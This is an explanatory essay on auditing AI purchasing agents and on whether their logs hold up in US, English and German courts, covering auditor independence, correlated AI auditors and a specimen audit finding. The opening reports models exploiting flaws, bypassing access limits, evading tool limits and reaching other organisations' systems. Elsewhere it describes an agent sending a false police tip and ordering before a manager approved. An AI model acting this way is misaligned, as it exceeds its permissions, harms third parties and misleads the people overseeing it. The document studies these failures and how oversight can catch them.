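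Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes similar behaviour elsewhere. Claude models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

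The late discovery did little practical harm in Philadelphia, mainly because the tip was marked as spam. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent more than two months looking for a suspect on the word of a witness who did not exist. Anthropic still lost some trust over the delay, which the police called "unacceptable".

Searching logs after the fact can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that it should have included. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, evidence of which had been in its files for about seven months.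 It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. That search found no further case as serious.

Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. If a human employee had sent the same tip, the police could question them, and a prosecutor could use the answers to prove that the employee knew the tip was false. The employer could also dismiss the employee, which would warn everyone else. If the model sent the tip, there may be no person who knew it was false when it went out, in which case a prosecutor would have nobody to charge with the offence.

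Suing an employee is often of limited use, because the employer is generally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, and few employees could repay a large loss. German courts also limit what an employer can recover from its staff, who usually pay nothing for slight negligence and only a share for ordinary negligence. The supplier would have claimed against the manufacturer even if a human buyer had placed the 14:05 order. By using an agent, the manufacturer mainly loses the threat of discipline, which gives a human buyer a personal reason to wait for approval.

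However, a correction can reach every copy of an agent at once, while a manager who reprimands one buyer has no such control over the others. Anthropic said publicly that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and the manufacturer could install a gate that holds every large order for approval from that afternoon on. A new instruction or a retrained model may still fail in a situation nobody tested, so the manufacturer should rerun the March cases before relying on the change.

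## Who should audit, and how the findings stand up in a dispute

The manufacturer could rerun those cases and report on the March orders itself, but the supplier would have little reason to accept the result. An outside auditor would be more convincing, unless the auditor used the same AI model as the purchasing agent or relied on a log that the manufacturer could rewrite. If the two firms still disagree, they may have to prove the same facts again in court, under rules that long predate software agents.

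### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes treat an auditor's independence as a yes-or-no matter of people and money. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an auditor of an AI agent can pass that test and still depend on the agent in other ways. They give every audit three grades from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
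|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model family, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the provider, but not the agent |
| 2 | A separate firm that the operator pays | At most a cloud host | Someone who falsified a record before committing it to a witnessed log |
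| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor | No AI component | Only someone who broke the protected hardware that produced the record |

Models from several vendors can also take part in an audit for the top grade in the middle column, as long as none of them is the agent's own model and an ordinary program does the decisive checks.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appointed the auditor, but the auditor ran the agent's own model on the agent's own account of events, the grades would be 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade would be 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify using the lowest grade by imagining someone who wants a good report they don't deserve. One weakness is enough for that person, because a captured auditor will sign anything, an auditor using the agent's model will miss what the agent missed, and altered evidence can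 support any story.

The lowest grade leaves out a lot, though. In their calculations, an in-house team with a different model and hardware-protected records (1, 3, 3) would find and report 51.6 per cent of the faults it found hardest, while an outside firm with 2 in every column would find and report 45.8 per cent of the same faults. A firm that buys an audit should therefore ask for all three grades.

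The first column also fits a contract dispute badly. An auditor whom the supplier chose and paid would be free of the manufacturer's control but depend on the other side. It would be fairer for the two firms to appoint the auditor jointly and split the fee.

The requirement in the middle column is easy to meet for clause A. A short program that compares order numbers, amounts and times contains no AI model, so it can't share the agent's blind spots. It could still rely on the same data as the agent, though. If it reads the grant log through the harness, any fault in the harness will affect it too, so it should read directly from the authorisation system. Different people should write the program and the agent's approval rule, so that one person's misreading of the clause doesn't affect both. Clauses C and D need a reader who understands text, so the auditor should use a person or another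 vendor's model.

Even well-protected evidence may cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a firm that collected pages from public web addresses and found that 74 of the responses were exactly 8,388,608 bytes long. That was the limit of the firm's reading program, so the program had probably cut them off. A hash of a shortened page can't verify the missing part. Each record that supports a finding should come with a note of whether the collection finished, what it was meant to cover, and what it left out and why. For the grant log, the note would list the missing hour on 24 March.

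### Why five auditors can be worth fewer than two

AI auditors that run on similar models will tend to miss the same faults, so a manufacturer that hires five of them instead of one reduces the risk of a missed fault much less than it might seem.

Suppose that each auditor misses a given fault with probability p, and count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The correlation between any two auditors' misses, written ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss together. The variance, which measures how much a result jumps around by chance, is then:

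```
one auditor:                        p(1 − p)
average of n correlated auditors:   p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n
average of m independent auditors:  p(1 − p) / m
```

The second line includes ρ because every pair of auditors that errs together makes the average less steady. To find how many independent auditors would be equally steady, set the second line equal to the third and solve for m:

```
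m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]
```

For five auditors with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.67. The result stays below 1/ρ, which here is 2, however many auditors the manufacturer adds.

Real correlations may be about that high. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine language models from seven families whose votes were equivalent to about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those models were grading generated text, so the figure is only weak evidence about audits.

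The formula describes how steady the panel's average is, but it does not give the chance that every auditor misses the same fault, which matters more to the supplier. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.44, the chance that all nine miss could be 4.64 or 0.94 per cent. The higher figure applies if some faults escape every model of this kind, as a cleverly worded instruction hidden in a document might. The lower one applies if some faults are just harder to detect than others. Tests on pairs of auditors cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers would have to test three or more together.

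### Where the 5.9 per cent figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit would find and report only 5.9 per cent of the faults that an agent had missed. Their agent compares purchase orders with invoices and delivery records and flags anything that doesn't match. An in-house team has a second agent, from the same model family, repeat the work using the provider's logs. The result depends on three assumed numbers:

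- Each agent misses 10 per cent of faults.
- Nine in ten of those misses have a cause that affects both agents.
- The team reports 60 per cent of what its agent finds.

In an example with 1,000 faults, the first agent misses 100, and the second agent misses 90 of those for the same reason. The first agent misses the other ten through mistakes that the second doesn't share, and the second catches 9.9 of them on average. The team then reports 60 per cent of those 9.9, or about 5.9 of the 100 faults that the first agent missed.

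The figure applies to two kinds of fault: an instruction hidden in a supplier's note and a duplicate invoice with a changed payee. The same audit would miss any case in which the operator had rewritten the log, because ordinary provider logs are not tamper-evident.

Nobody has measured any of this on a real audit. Under other plausible assumptions, the 5.9 per cent figure ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The calculation also ignores whatever the human auditors would find by themselves, so it doesn't show that internal audit misses 94 per cent of agents' errors. Even when the assumptions change, a second agent built on the same model adds little, and the manufacturer would usually get more from a simple matching program.

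### What a certificate is worth

The manufacturer might instead show the supplier a certificate for its AI management system, the policies and procedures by which it governs its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems, including what auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which bars them from selling clients advice on the systems they certify. A certifier that has done a client's internal audits should also normally wait two years before certifying that client.

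Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the standard covers who controls the auditor but not shared models or alterable evidence. A more basic limit for the supply contract is that a certificate shows only that a certifier found suitable procedures at the manufacturer. A firm with suitable procedures can still send an order fifteen minutes before its approval. The certificate might help the manufacturer argue that it took care, but it provides almost no evidence about any of the 39 large orders.

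A named person should sign the audit, whoever carries it out. Ghanem and Al-Bander let AI systems gather evidence but not issue the audit opinion. A court would probably also want a person to issue the opinion, since lawyers can cross-examine that person about how they reached it.

### Getting the records into a US court

In US federal court, the Federal Rules of Evidence require a party that offers a record to authenticate it first, with enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the record is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

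The party can often avoid calling a witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify that an electronic system produced the record and that the system gives accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), an expert can certify that a copy, such as a grant log the auditor has copied onto a separate disk, has the same hash as the original.

Certificates fail when they don't address accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, examines 19 federal opinions on the rule from 2020 to early 2026. In one, a Mississippi court ruled that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address whether the tracking system was accurate. Only two parties in the 19 cases used Rule 901(b)(9) to authenticate their evidence. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned a simpler method,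 testimony from a witness who knows about the item. The manufacturer should therefore be ready to have an engineer testify about how the harness writes its log.

The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. But the federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so a machine's output is often not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), an appeals court accepted a Google Earth image with a pin and coordinates marking where border agents had arrested a man, because the program had placed the pin automatically. The court explained that the pin would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it by hand.

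Records that people write can be admitted as evidence under Rule 803(6) as business records. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event, and the firm must have kept such records as a regular practice. The judge can still exclude a record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy.

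| Record from March | How a party could authenticate it | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's entry for the 14:05 order | An engineer's certificate under Rule 902(13) | Usually not, because no person made the entry |
| The manager's approval at 14:20 | The manager, or a certificate for the grant log | Probably not, because giving approval is an act with legal effect and not a report of one |
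| An order book that the supplier's staff typed | A certificate from the person who keeps it | Yes, but admissible as a business record |
| An engineer's email about early orders | The email system's records, or the engineer | Not when the supplier offers it against the engineer's employer |

The agent's own sentences fit this scheme poorly. If the agent wrote "a manager has approved this order" in an email, no person made that assertion, so the hearsay rule probably does not exclude it. The supplier could easily argue that the sentence proves nothing about the manager, but that argument concerns the sentence's weight as evidence, not its admissibility.

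The law professor Jeffrey Bellin considers this a gap in the rules. In the abstract of a forthcoming article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then admit some AI statements through the existing exceptions, as they do with statements by people. This seems a sensible way to separate the purchasing agent's claims about what a manager did from the entry "order sent", which the harness writes automatically.

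### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried another approach in its proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied Rule 702's standard for expert witnesses, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. A party might otherwise avoid that standard by submitting an AI system's conclusion directly to the court.

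The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts, as well as oral testimony in January 2026. Many people thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. Civil-liberties lawyers replied that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts.

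On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but did not publish it again. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) told the judiciary's standing committee, which met in June, that technology experts should examine the draft first. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence", normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and requires the party to give notice before trial. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should also consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

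The committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed a rule at all, according to the lawyers' group LCJ in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* now describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if revived, the rule could not take effect before December 2029.

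The rule would have made little difference to clause A, because it covers only output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. An entry showing that an order went out at 14:05 records an event, whereas a language model's view that the buyer's forecasts were "reasonable" under clause D is much closer to an opinion. An auditor who wants to use such a view should testify as an expert and be ready to defend the model's error rate, since Rule 702 already applies to experts who rely on AI.

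The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on faked evidence and is keeping it in reserve. Under the draft, a supplier who suggests that AI might have written the manufacturer's log could get an inquiry only by first presenting evidence from which a court could find that the log was fabricated. The manufacturer would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. Deepfake challenges are still rare. Only 15 of 931 federal judges in a survey had faced one, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

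### England and the Post Office cases

English courts are more trusting and presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. Between 1984 and 2000, a statute required prosecutors to prove that a computer had operated properly before they used its records. Parliament repealed the requirement after the Law Commission advised that it served no useful purpose, and the older presumption applied again.

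The Post Office's prosecutions over its Horizon system showed how badly this could go wrong. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of post office branches. When it showed money missing, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases connected with Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

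Fujitsu and the Post Office held nearly all the evidence of faults in Horizon that anyone would have needed to challenge the presumption. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, largely because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the system's problems. In many cases it had not even obtained the detailed audit data that Fujitsu kept. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

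From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice held a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. Any resulting reform might therefore not affect two firms suing each other over a contract.

In a civil case, the supplier could displace the presumption with evidence of a relevant fault. If the manufacturer's harness silently dropped refused tool calls, as SWE-agent did in the tests by Dai and colleagues, the judge would have good reason to doubt that its log was complete. The supplier has to learn about the fault first, so it should ask early for the harness's bug reports, change history and any earlier audits. The presumption also does little to show that the agent behaved properly, because an agent that orders before approval may be running on a computer that works correctly.

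### How a German court would treat the log

German civil courts have no hearsay rule and no jury. The judge weighs all the evidence freely, so the parties would argue more about how far to believe the log than about whether the court may consider it.

German courts treat an approval much like a signed paper document if a manager signs it with a "qualified" electronic signature, which requires an identity check and a certified device. The other side can then challenge its authenticity only with facts that raise serious doubt. An ordinary digital signature by the harness does not have this status. EU law also presumes that entries in a "qualified" electronic ledger, which a supervised provider runs, are intact and in the right order.

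A party to a German case has no general right to search the other side's files. The judge can order a party to produce particular documents, but the supplier usually has to know roughly which documents it needs. Contract terms that give the supplier access to records and an independent audit therefore matter more in Germany than in the United States, where each side can demand relevant documents before trial.

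### When the log is missing

An auditor can report that an order is undecidable, but a judge has to decide the case. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses. In all three countries that would normally be the supplier, because it alleges the breach.

Any approval of the 24 March order would have been recorded in the lost hour of the grant log. In an English or US civil case, the supplier would have to show that the manager more likely than not gave no approval. The manufacturer could point out that, of the other 37 large orders in its log, managers approved 36 on time. That record is not direct evidence about 24 March, but a judge might well find it enough, particularly if a manager remembers approving the order. German judges need to be more firmly convinced. They also expect a party with inside knowledge to give details, so the manufacturer would have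 to state who approved the order and when. If it did not, the court could accept the supplier's account.

How the record was lost also matters. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act if a party should have expected a lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information, and the lost information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. It may presume the information was unfavourable only if the party *intended* to deprive the other side of it. A storage failure on 24 March, before anyone had complained, would probably bring no penalty, but deleting the agent's log in July, after the supplier's questions in June, could bring a heavy one.

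If a manufacturer destroys a document to keep the supplier from using it, a German court can treat the supplier's account of the document as proved. English judges may also draw inferences against a party that destroyed evidence or, in some cases, never created it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), a ship's employee had lost hearing and the employer had failed in its duty to measure the noise on board. The Court of Appeal held that in such a case a court should judge the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. By analogy, a manufacturer that promised in the contract to log every approval but never switched the log on should not expect to benefit from the missing records.

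The parties can also settle some of this in advance, as the suggested contract term on missing records does.

### Agreeing whose record prevails

Firms that exchange orders electronically have long made such agreements. A model contract that the European Commission recommended in 1994 treats each party's properly kept message records as evidence of the facts in them, unless someone proves otherwise. Bank contracts often go further and make the bank's own statement of a debt conclusive unless it contains an obvious error. English courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses, but not to protect fraud. German courts are stricter with standard terms that shift the burden of proof.

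A conclusive clause would be a mistake for the supply contract. Horizon showed what can happen when one party's computer has the last word and the other party can't inspect it. The two firms could instead choose the better-placed record for each fact and leave it open to challenge:

The supplier's order book is evidence of which orders it received, when, and for what amount. The buyer's authorisation system is evidence of which orders a manager approved, and when. Each record stands unless the other party shows that it is wrong. A party that relies on its own system must disclose that system's known faults and any changes to it during the period.

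The last sentence is the one the sub-postmasters needed. The buyer may resist it because lists of known faults can embarrass a firm, so the parties could agree to show the lists only to the auditor and the lawyers.

### A specimen finding

An auditor's finding should let a judge see what the auditor checked and where the evidence runs out. This is how a finding on the March orders might read, if the two firms had appointed the auditor jointly:

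| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Before the agent placed any order above 10,000 euros, excluding VAT, with the supplier between 1 and 31 March, a listed manager approved that order and amount in the authorisation system. "Order" means a single purchase order. The parties agreed this wording before we saw the records. |
| Evidence | We took the grant log directly from the authorisation system and the order book directly from the supplier. The manufacturer gave us the agent's log. Both of the manufacturer's logs match the checkpoints that an outside witness holds. The agent's log contains 38 large orders and the supplier's book contains those 38 and one more. A program without any AI component compared the records, and both parties have a copy of it. |
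| Verdict | **Contradicted.** The agent placed order 4472, for 12,400 euros, at 14:05 on 12 March. The manager approved it at 14:20. Grant numbers run without a gap from the creation of the order until 14:05, so we are satisfied that the system recorded no earlier approval. Another 36 orders complied. |
| Gaps | Two orders are undecidable. The grant log for 10:00 to 11:00 on 24 March is lost, and one order went out at 10:40 that day. A backup, or a grant number on the supplier's copy, might settle it. An order for 13,100 euros on 18 March has no grant, and we could not establish whether the agent or an employee sent it. Sign-in records might show this. The agent may therefore have broken the rule once, twice or three times. |
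| Disputed points | The harness logged a click on "approve" under the manager's account at 14:03 on 12 March. We did not count it, because the claim requires approval in the authorisation system. A court may decide that clause A itself does not. The supplier also argues that two orders of 9,000 euros on one afternoon were really one. On that reading there is one more violation, and the verdict is the same. |
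| Limits | We checked clause A for one month and one supplier. We did not examine whether anyone intended the breach, what loss it caused, or whether the buyer kept to clauses B, C and D. An order missing from both the agent's log and the supplier's book would not appear in our results. |
| Signature | The name of the auditor responsible, who will answer questions on this finding in court. |
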